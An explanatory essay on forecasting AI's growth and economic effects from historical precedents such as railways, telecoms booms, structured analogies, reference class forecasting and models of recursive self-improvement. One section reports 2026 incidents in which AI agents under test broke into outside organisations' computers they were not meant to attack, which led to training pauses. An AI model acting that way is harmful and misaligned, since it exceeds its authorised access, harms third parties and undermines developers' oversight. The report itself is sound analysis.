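Electricity and computers each took decades to raise productivity, but two cases can't show how long AI will take, and a forecaster who dislikes what they suggest can easily find a third. Researchers have developed ways to combine several precedents so that the forecast depends less on who picks them. In tests against real outcomes, these methods usually beat unaided judgement but still made large errors.

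### The railway and the space programme

In 1965 the historian Bruce Mazlish edited *The Railroad and the Space Program*, a book NASA sponsored to anticipate how space flight would affect American life. The contributors studied particular episodes of American railway history and aimed to use the railway's effect in one area, such as the economy, to infer the likely effect of space flight in the same area. Robert Fogel, who had published his estimate of the railways' social saving the year before, wrote a chapter.

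In *The Railroad and the Space Program Revisited*, Launius (2014) calls the result "disappointing at the time". He still thinks railway history can help with the narrower question of how a government can get private companies to invest in space. American governments offered railway companies land grants, tax breaks, subsidies and monopolies, and relaxed some of their rules on labour and safety. Some of these measures failed outright, and others did unintended harm. His longer work from the same year, *Historical Analogs for the Stimulation of Space Commerce*, draws on case studies of public works and of cooperation between government and business.

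The narrower question is easier because historians can check the records to see whether land grants got track built, while "what will space flight do to society?" specifies no quantity or date. The 1965 contributors also had only one precedent, so they couldn't compare it with another to see where the railway might be a poor guide. Railways changed America largely by opening land to farmers and towns, whereas satellites have mattered mostly for communication, imaging and navigation.

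Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons have the same weakness, and Hatz notes that two of the works she reviewed discuss it. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the nuclear case is a sample of one and that its records may be biased. Ord adds that nobody can rerun history with one thing changed. For example, before anyone had built a bomb, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret. According to another of the reviewed works, he had limited or ambiguous success at best, and we can't find out how the 1940s would have gone without him.

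People who rely on one case also tend to choose a famous one. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina argue that people who call for a "Manhattan Project" for AI are borrowing the authority of a well-known success. They think the wartime project to build the atomic bomb succeeded partly because physicists had already settled the main science and the goal was clear. They prefer to compare AI with the electricity grid, which grew piecemeal, and suspect that people avoid this comparison because it is dull.

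A comparison written in about 2019 put the Manhattan Project's cost at about $30 billion in today's money and found no AI project anywhere near it. That part of its argument is now out of date, because Meta's Hyperion data centre alone costs that much. Any judgement of how similar AI is to a precedent needs a date, because AI is still changing.

### Five steps for using several analogies

In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) suspected that people usually stop looking once they find an analogy that supports what they already expect. In one of their examples, the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after officials settled on Milford Haven in Wales as the most comparable site and looked no further. Critics observed that Milford Haven hadn't operated for long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran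 aground near there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

Their procedure, structured analogies, makes experts search more widely and takes the final step out of their hands:

1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the situation and, where possible, lists the outcomes it could have. Unbiased experts, or experts with opposing biases, advise on the wording.
2. The administrator recruits at least five experts who are likely to know of similar situations.
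3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
4. The expert lists the similarities and differences, rates each analogy from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one on the administrator's list.
5. The administrator turns the ratings into a forecast by a fixed rule. Green and Armstrong used the outcome of whichever analogy the expert had rated highest.

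For example, one expert had to predict the result of a hostile bid for a telephone company. The expert thought of a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover had the highest rating and its outcome matched "succeeds at about the price offered", so that became the forecast.

The fixed rule matters because experts don't always follow their own analogies. Green and Armstrong asked the experts for predictions after the rating. In 22 cases the prediction contradicted the analogies the expert had just listed. Only 25% of those predictions were right, while the rule would have got 45% right.

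### Eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, disguising most of them so that experts wouldn't recognise them. In one, artists occupied a gallery to demand government support. In another, a country threatened to bomb its neighbour's new dam. Experts chose from three to six possible outcomes for each conflict, either using structured analogies or without any method.

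| Forecasts | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | | 28% |
| Experts without the method | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 97 | 46% |
| – from experts with one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| – from experts with two or more | 44 | 56% |
| – from experts with two or more and direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

The percentages are averages over the conflicts, and accuracy varied widely from one conflict to another. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 92% of the time for the dam but only 8% for the telephone company. Unaided experts did better than structured analogies on one conflict, a nurses' pay dispute. Experts with at least five years in conflict management did slightly worse than the rest, and discussing the problem with colleagues didn't help.

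The gain from 32% to 46% probably overstates the method's benefit slightly. When experts in the structured group couldn't think of any analogy, Green and Armstrong counted their forecasts as unaided. This was reasonable, because those experts hadn't used the method, but an organisation that adopts it will also have experts who can't think of an analogy. Including their 44 forecasts lowers the accuracy of everyone asked to use structured analogies to roughly 42%. The 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts, so its margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way.

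### From disputes to technologies

Green and Armstrong expected their method to work for other complex situations with several analogies, but they tested it only on conflicts. A conflict usually ends when a few people make a decision, and the forecaster chooses from a short list of outcomes. An expert can choose the right outcome from a list of three without knowing much about its size or timing. The growth of a technology depends on millions of decisions over many years, and forecasting AI's growth mostly means estimating its size and timing.

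Forecasters also have little direct experience of the historical cases. When experts knew their analogy only from other people's accounts, 37% of the forecasts were right, compared with 49% when they or someone close to them had lived through it. Many people who worked in telecoms during the crash of 2000 could still advise a forecaster, but nobody remembers the railway panic of 1873. Forecasters know most historical analogues for AI only second-hand, so 37% is a more realistic guide to the value of these analogues than 60%.

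The results should carry over best to questions about AI that resemble a conflict, such as whether a few companies will cut their investment, because a small number of executives decide and the answer is yes or no. The question of how fast training computation will grow is much less like anything in the experiment.

### Reference class forecasting

Structured analogies uses a few cases rated for similarity, whereas reference class forecasting uses as many cases as possible and little detail about each. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, divides reference class forecasting into three steps. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, finds the distribution of their results, and places the new project in it.

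Flyvbjerg illustrates the idea with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who joined a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team ignored this and finished after eight years.

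The first guesses took what Kahneman called the inside view, which starts from the plan and its details. The expert's answer took the outside view, which starts from what happened to others. Statisticians combine the two by moving the forecaster's own estimate towards the class average:

forecast = class average + r × (own estimate − class average),

where r runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well such estimates have predicted results in the past. If teams like Kahneman's take 8.5 years on average, this one expects two, and r is 0.2, the forecast is 8.5 + 0.2 × (2 − 8.5), or 7.2 years. That still leaves out the 40% chance of never finishing.

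The best-known evidence for the outside view comes from transport. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2005) compared forecast and actual traffic for 27 rail and 183 road projects in 14 countries. In its main results, more than nine in ten rail forecasts were too high, and passenger numbers were on average 51% lower than forecast. Half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20%, but the errors went in both directions, and actual traffic was on average about 10% higher than forecast. Neither rail nor road forecasts had become more accurate over 30 years.

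A city that expects 100,000 passengers a day on its new metro should therefore plan for about 49,000, unless it has reason to think its forecasters are better than everyone else's. This calculation depends on which cases are included. Flyvbjerg and colleagues left out two German railways as outliers because their traffic was so far above forecast. Including them reduces the average shortfall from 51% to 40%, and the city should then plan for 60,000. The study also counts only the first year of traffic, when people may not yet have changed how they travel.

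Flyvbjerg and colleagues don't think uncertainty alone can explain the rail errors, because nearly all of them are in the same direction. Rail promoters often compete for public money, and a high forecast helps them win it. Managers and researchers named deliberate slanting as one of the two main reasons rail forecasts were wrong. AI companies that need investors have a similar incentive to forecast high demand for data centres. An outside view of their forecasts would start by comparing past forecasts from companies raising money with those companies' later sales.

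The Danish road forecasts failed for a different reason. Traffic fell after the oil crises of the 1970s, and forecasters built the fall into their models as if it would last. When traffic recovered in the 1980s, the forecasts' average error grew from 3% to 55%.

Flyvbjerg admits that a reference class is harder to choose for an unfamiliar technology, and that the outside view can fail to predict outcomes more extreme than anything on record. His method works best for a project that is new to the people planning it but familiar elsewhere, such as a city's first metro. That description fits a large data centre fairly well, but not AI as a whole.

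### Forecasting new products from old ones

Companies have to forecast sales of a product before anybody has bought one, so they often borrow the sales curve of an earlier product. The usual tool is the Bass model, which assumes that some people buy a new product of their own accord and others copy them:

new buyers in a year = (p + q × Y/m) × (m − Y).

Here Y is the number of people who have already bought the product, m the number who eventually will, p the strength of independent buying and q the strength of imitation. Forecasters take p and q from the earlier product. Most researchers recommend estimating m separately, such as with a survey. New purchases peak after about ln(q/p)/(p + q) years. If q is 0.4, the peak comes after six years when p is 0.03 and after nine years when p is 0.01. Choosing the wrong earlier product can therefore shift the forecast of a factory's busiest year by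 three years, even if the estimate of m is perfect.

Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales*, tested the approach on American consumer electronics. They used 23 older products, including black-and-white televisions, fax machines and camcorders, to forecast the yearly sales of 21 newer ones, including digital cameras, DVD players and smartphones. Earlier studies had much less data. In one, managers at a satellite television company judged that subscriptions would grow like those of cable television in the 1980s rather than like sales of colour televisions in the 1960s. That study reported promising results, but it had only five later observations to compare with its forecasts, whereas Goodwin and colleagues had 210.

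All four methods they tried tended to produce high percentage errors, even on a measure more lenient than the usual one. They divided each error by the product's average yearly sales over the whole period, because dividing by sales in the same year makes a small miss in the first year, when sales are tiny, into a very large percentage. Suppose a product sells 2,000, 10,000 and 18,000 units in its first three years, and the forecast was 6,000, 10,000 and 12,000. The average error is 78% on the usual measure and 33% on theirs.

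Averaging several earlier products worked better than relying on the single most similar one, though using more than five or six brought little further gain. This seems to contradict Green and Armstrong, who tried four ways of combining all their experts' analogies and got 39% or 40% of forecasts right, compared with 46% using the top-rated analogy alone. The difference may come from the type of forecast, because numbers that are too high and too low can offset each other in an average, while two poor analogies can outweigh a good one when the forecast is an outcome chosen from a list. Green and Armstrong's gap could also be due to chance, since it comes from only eight conflicts.

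The test was probably easier than a real forecast. Goodwin and colleagues removed older products whose sales didn't fit the Bass model, reasonably arguing that a manager would do the same. But a manager can't know in advance whether the new product will fit the model. In a later review, *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series* (2014), the same three researchers concluded that no single method is likely to be accurate. They recommended building the forecast around a formal model instead of unstructured judgement, and found that published forecasts rarely include a range.

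### A worked example: will investment fall before 2031?

As an illustration, we can forecast whether the largest American technology firms (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) will cut their combined capital expenditure by more than 20% from the previous year in any calendar year from 2027 to 2030. If they spend $755 billion in 2026, as Wachter and Wachter expected, a total below $604 billion in 2027 would count as such a cut.

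Nearly every investment boom ends eventually, so the past cases need a time limit too. The years 2027 to 2030 are the fifth to eighth after 2022, the last year before the AI boom. The table covers the fifth to eighth years of five earlier booms, counted the same way.

| Case | Last year before the boom | Fifth to eighth years | Cut of more than 20%? | Similarity (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American telecoms | 1995 | 2000–2003 | Yes | 7 |
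| Cloud data centres of the large technology firms | 2010 | 2015–2018 | No | 6 |
| American railways | 1867 | 1872–1875 | Yes | 5 |
| British railways | 1843 | 1848–1851 | Yes | 4 |
| American power companies after the Second World War | 1945 | 1950–1953 | No | 3 |

The outcomes and starting years are based on the broad history of each boom. Anyone publishing the forecast would have to check them against yearly accounts, and should ask at least five experts for ratings. Telecoms gets the highest rating because private companies were building for digital traffic with equipment that becomes outdated quickly. The cloud data centres belonged to much the same firms as today's, but those firms could easily pay for them out of earnings. The power companies are the least similar because they were regulated monopolies with steady demand.

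Green and Armstrong's rule would take the outcome of the telecoms boom and forecast a cut. To get a probability, we can divide the ratings of the cases that had a cut by the sum of all the ratings:

(7 + 5 + 4) / (7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3) = 16/25 = 64%.

Each change in the next table starts again from the original list and ratings.

| Change | Probability of a cut |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| Rate all five cases equally | 60% |
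| Trust the crashes more: telecoms 9, American railways 7, British railways 6, cloud 3, power 2 | 81% |
| Trust the technology firms' own record more: cloud 9, telecoms 5, power 4, American railways 3, British railways 2 | 43% |
| Replace British railways with the American interstate highways of the 1960s (no cut), also rated 4 | 48% |
| Replace the power companies with American shale oil, where companies cut spending sharply in 2015, also rated 3 | 76% |
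| Compare AI in 2026 with telecoms in 1996 instead of 1999 | 36% |

The forecast ranges from 36% to 81% across these choices, and a reasonable person could defend any of them. Green and Armstrong's rule is even more sensitive. Raising the cloud rating from 6 to 8 would reverse its forecast but lower the weighted figure only from 64% to 59%.

Even if everyone agreed on the list and the ratings, the forecast would still be uncertain, because five cases contain very little information. If they were random draws from a much larger set of booms, three cuts out of five would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Gildea's 200 booms would narrow that range, but his 75% figure counts busts rather than cuts in investment, and it doesn't limit them to these four years.

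The inside view can still improve the estimate. A 64% chance over four years is the same as a chance of about 22.5% in each year, if every year is equally risky. But the firms have already committed to data centres that will open over the next two years, so a large cut in 2027 looks less likely than one in 2029. If we put the chance for 2027 at 5% and leave the other years alone, the total becomes

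1 − 0.95 × 0.775³ ≈ 56%.

This 5% is a guess too, but anyone who disagrees can change it and see the effect. If 2027 passes without a cut and nothing else changes, the chance for the remaining three years is about 54%.

A forecast of 56% is only slightly more informative than a coin toss. Even if it were exactly right, its expected Brier score would be 0.246, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. Combining the precedents is more useful for showing which disagreements matter. The largest change in the table, from 64% to 36%, came from assuming a different stage of the AI boom while keeping every rating the same. Evidence about the boom's stage, such as how much of the new computing capacity paying customers already use, would improve the forecast more than another argument about how closely AI resembles a railway.

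## Looking for the points where AI differs from its precedents

The last test is to identify what limited a precedent's growth and ask whether the same limit applies to AI. A similarity rating doesn't explain why the growth stopped, because it is a single number for how closely the precedent resembles AI.

The best evidence about a limit comes from places where it did not apply. Toronto's library doubled in about ten years when Ontario paid for the books, while Harvard's took 32 years, so a lack of money probably held most libraries back. American manufacturers took up unit drive when they built new plants in the 1920s, which suggests that old buildings caused much of the earlier delay.

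| Precedent | What limited its growth | Does the same limit bind AI? | Effect on a forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research libraries | Budgets, which had to grow as fast as the collections | Yes, for training, which needs ever more money and chips | Slower growth once either runs short |
| Universities | Teachers, and public money per student | Hardly for teachers, since a company can copy a model, but each user needs chips | Wider reach, with less loss of quality |
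| Railways | Routes with enough traffic to pay for the track | Loosely, because agents can use AI many times for each request a person makes | A higher ceiling that is harder to estimate |
| Electricity in factories | Old buildings and the work of reorganising | Partly, because offices have rules and contracts instead of shafts | Some delay, probably shorter in new firms |

When one limit on growth is removed, growth continues only until it reaches the next. A forecaster who removes "teachers" from the second row therefore has to replace it with "chips" and find out how fast the chip supply is growing.

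### Copying a trained model

A university that doubles in size needs twice as many teachers, but an AI company can copy a trained model like any other file. It can also move all its users to a better model within days, whereas each factory owner had to install unit drive (a separate electric motor for each machine) in their own factory.

The copies still need chips and electricity. *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), a Bank of Canada working paper, estimates that American spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025. Raw computing capacity grew by more than 200% a year, roughly tripling, and quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000%, or about 21-fold. Each unit of capacity therefore produced about seven times as much as it had a year earlier.

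The 21-fold figure depends on how quickly prices fell for a fixed level of performance and on estimates of how fast algorithms improved, rather than on a count of useful work. A price cut that merely reduced a company's profit margin could look like extra output. The growth in capacity is the safer starting point for forecasting how many people AI can serve, because it doesn't assume that software will keep improving at the same pace.

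Copies of a model also share its faults. A flaw can affect all the model's users at once, whereas a bad lecturer misleads one class, and the company may have to withdraw every copy. AI use could therefore fall overnight, while railways usually closed line by line.

### AI's part in its own development

Most technologies help to produce more of themselves. Railways carried iron and coal for building more railways, and engineers design new chips on computers. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) accept that such feedback is common and ask how strong it is in AI. They call acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or training computation. They cite research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors that found feedback well below the level needed for this.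 Ideas became harder to find, so steady progress required ever more research.

AI companies have handed more of their own work to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that people wrote the company's code until 2023, and between 2023 and 2025 they also pasted in short pieces from chatbots. Coding agents then began to write and edit whole files. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model, Claude, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading it.

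Anthropic nevertheless found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress. Even if the 26% took no time at all, and the other 74% took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real gain could be larger because AI also helps with the work that people lead, but speeding up a quarter of the work is not enough by itself to double the pace.

Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of the feedback by multiplying three numbers:

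strength = *r* × *s* × 6.5.

*r* is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computation to reach the same ability. *s* is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 6.5 is the number of points a model gains when efficiency rises by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. Progress sustains itself if the product of these three numbers is greater than 1.

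Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1, and *s* must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. To reach the threshold, Anthropic's research productivity would have to rise by about 15% when its staff switched from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

The best available estimate of *s* is about 9%. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold productivity gain, which gives an *s* of ln 4 / 16, or 0.087. Meeting the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

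With *s* at 0.087, the strength of the feedback is about 0.56. If a company permanently adds 10% to its research effort, its algorithms eventually become about 10% more efficient than they would have been. Better models then add another 5.6%, then 3.2%, and so on, to a total of about 23%. The feedback more than doubles the benefit, but each round is smaller than the last. If the strength were above 1, each round would be larger than the one before.

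These inputs are uncertain enough to change the answer. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, *r* would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, which the 9% already exceeds. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, and even a twofold gain over 16 points gives only 4%. Cunningham and colleagues still expect the return to rise as models improve. In a METR (2026) note, two of the nine economists called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

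A shortage of computation is one of several things that could stop an acceleration after it began. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, which took about 90% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Ten times as many AI researchers would achieve less if they had to share the same chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how well extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computation, but the results are inconclusive.

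AI may also improve only some parts of its own training. Suppose training has two stages that each take half the computation, and AI cuts the computation for one of them by a factor of a hundred. The total falls only to 50.5% of what it was, and further work on that stage barely reduces it. Progress therefore speeds up only temporarily, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

A METR test suggests that it can be hard to improve an algorithm people have already worked on for a long time. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements had together made the training 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each for computing, but the models made only small contributions. This is one narrow task, and ideas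 that nobody has tried yet may be easier to improve.

The companies are spending much more on AI labour for research. In July 2026, OpenAI said the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduced a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from near zero in February to roughly $600 in late August. The agents' share of computation can't keep growing this fast. If it had started at 0.1%, it would have reached 10% and could grow at most tenfold more.

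Predictions about how much AI will speed up its own development differ widely. In August 2025, METR asked about the chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computation, would triple by 2029. The median was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. These forecasts aren't directly comparable, because a system could build its successor without tripling the growth rate. On present evidence, forecasters shouldn't assume that AI will speed up its own development without limit, but the upper end of their forecasts should allow for it.

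### Acting unasked, and the pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the computers of outside organisations they weren't meant to attack. Both companies then paused some of their training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and a delay to its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

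Another incident in September led OpenAI to announce a broader pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

Safety had much less influence on the pace of railway building than it has on AI development, because Parliament required brakes on every carriage only after most of the British network existed. Nuclear power is a closer precedent, because accidents and new safety rules delayed plants and raised their cost while utilities were still building them.

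Epoch AI estimates that training computation doubles about every 158 days. At that rate, stopping all training for two weeks would leave computation only 6% below the old trend, while a six-month stop would leave it 55% below and a year's stop 80%. These figures assume that growth then resumes at the old rate. Some of the loss could be temporary, because companies would keep receiving chips during a pause and could use them when training resumes.

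Governments and local residents can also slow growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, about 11% of what the five largest builders expected to spend in 2026 alone. The effect so far is modest, but it depends on political decisions, which growth curves can't predict.

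### Farming and industry as rival precedents

People who expect much faster change often take as their precedents the two occasions when the whole economy began to grow much faster, rather than a single technology within it. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted a model to estimates of world output over two million years. The version he preferred has three periods of exponential growth.

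| Period | Doubling time of world output | Speed-up over the period before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |
| A possible next period | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 246 to 144 times |

The last row assumes that the next speed-up will be like one of the earlier two. World output actually doubles about every 15 years, and Hanson attributes the difference to the change from farming to industry still being under way. In a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote that the record only "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

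Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, names machine intelligence at or above human level as a possible cause of the next speed-up in growth. Econlib (2008) quotes it as saying that growth would become 60 to 250 times faster, and that an economy now doubling in about 15 years would soon double in a week to a month. These numbers don't quite agree, because a 15-year doubling time would fall to between three weeks and three months. The range of a week to a month fits the 6.3-year doubling time in Hanson's model much better.

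Hanson tested his method by fitting it to data up to 1900 and predicting the growth of world output over the next century. Output actually increased 37-fold. His preferred model predicted a 22-fold increase, while an alternative that added several exponentials together predicted 35-fold. But industry was already growing in 1900, so neither result tests whether the method can predict a new period before it begins.

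A forecaster in 1700 would have been a better test. Using Hanson's figures for hunting and farming, they would have predicted a next doubling time of 909/246, or about 3.7 years. That is shorter than the 15 years we observe, but much closer than a forecast that farming's 909 years would continue. The method is less encouraging on timing. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as farming or hunting, the next period would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Hanson's other calculations give later dates, including 2067 and 2075, and he concludes that timing is harder to estimate than growth rates.

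The Council of Economic Advisers also uses the Industrial Revolution in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a White House paper from January 2026, to ask whether AI could let some countries pull far ahead of others, as industry did. The estimates it collects of AI's effect on output run from about 1% to more than 45%, but the highest figures mix a total increase with an annual growth rate. One study estimates that AI could raise American output by up to 45% over ten years, which adds about 3.8% a year. An older paper by Hanson describes an economy that grows by 45% *every* year once machines can do all human work, which would double output in under two years. The Council largely excludes AI of that kind from its analysis, so most of its estimates are for a much less capable technology than Hanson's.

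Two speed-ups are too few to give a reliable base rate, because the estimate depends on whether we count by years or by doublings of world output. Two in two million years is one per million years, or a 0.005% chance in the next fifty years. But in Hanson's model, output doubled only about 26 times in that time, or 13 times per speed-up. At the present rate, it will double about 3.3 times in the next fifty years, which gives a chance of about 24%. Counting by doublings makes sense if a larger economy produces more of the discoveries that could start a new period of growth, but two cases are too few to tell whether it does.

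Historians could also read the same record without any separate periods. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the faster growth of the last two centuries could come from a new kind of growth or from one continuous acceleration. In the second view, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

growth rate = *a* × (world output)^*B*.

If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If it is above zero, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. A commenter on Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* estimates *B* at about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BCE. An economy ten times as large would then have a growth rate about 3.5 times as high.

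The twentieth century fits this model badly. Output grew 37-fold, so a *B* of 0.55 would have made growth about seven times as fast by 2000. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* describes growth as roughly constant since 1900. It still gives some weight to explosive growth, partly because the long record contains large increases that nobody fully understands, and partly because many economic models predict it if machines can replace workers very effectively. The second reason doesn't depend on having more than two historical cases, but it applies only if AI can do nearly all the work.

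### How often progress jumps

Technologies offer many more cases than world economic history does. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

The researchers measured a jump by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a record stands at 600 units, has been rising by two a year, and reaches 800 five years later. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the jump is 95 years. They counted a jump of 10 to 100 years as moderate and anything longer as large. They called a jump robust if, in their judgement, the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure obvious.

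The study found 88 jumps, 39 of them large, in 20 of the 38 trends. Where the jumps occurred is at least as informative as the total.

| Kind of measure | Example | Trends studied | Trends with a jump | Trends with a large jump | Jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | Size of the largest ship | 16 | 13 | 11 | 73 |
| Technical feature | Brightness of artificial light | 8 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
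| Performance of a product | Cotton cleaned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Other | Number of books produced | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Most of the jumps in Grace (2020), *Discontinuous progress in history*, were in features, which people can push to an extreme without making the product much more useful. One example is the *Great Eastern*, a ship that weighed about five times as much as any before it, never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. None of the six measures of performance had a large jump, but with so few cases the true rate could still be nearly 40%. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and the accuracy of image recognition in 2012, had no jumps equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate.

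Some jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. The first aeroplane, in 1903, flew at about the speed a record-setting ocean liner averaged in 1909, but it couldn't cross an ocean. Planes became faster and flew further each year, and the first non-stop Atlantic flight in 1919 was about four times as fast as the best liner. AI research could follow the same pattern if models improve steadily but can't complete a project alone until they become reliable enough. The number of projects AI completed alone would then jump, though someone who also tracked reliability might have predicted it.

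Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust jump. Some of those trends cover centuries, so estimating the chance of a jump in AI over the next ten years requires a rate. The average was 0.001 such jumps per trend per year, or about 1% over a decade. Counting by new records gives a much higher estimate. About 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps, so an AI measure with five new records a year would have about a 50% chance of one over ten years. The second method probably overstates the risk, because a measure updated so often has less time to move between records.

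Selection weakens the base rate further. The researchers deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and they describe 32% as at best an upper bound for trends in general. If these 38 had come from a pool of 200 similar trends and the other 162 had no large jumps, the rate would be 6%. The 32% could also be an undercount, because they didn't examine the full history of every trend and could have missed jumps.

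Years of earlier progress are also a strange unit for measuring jumps in something that already grows as fast as AI. Training computation grows fivefold a year, so a ten-year jump would require a nearly ten-million-fold increase at once. AI could therefore change far faster than any of these precedents without producing a jump that the study would count.
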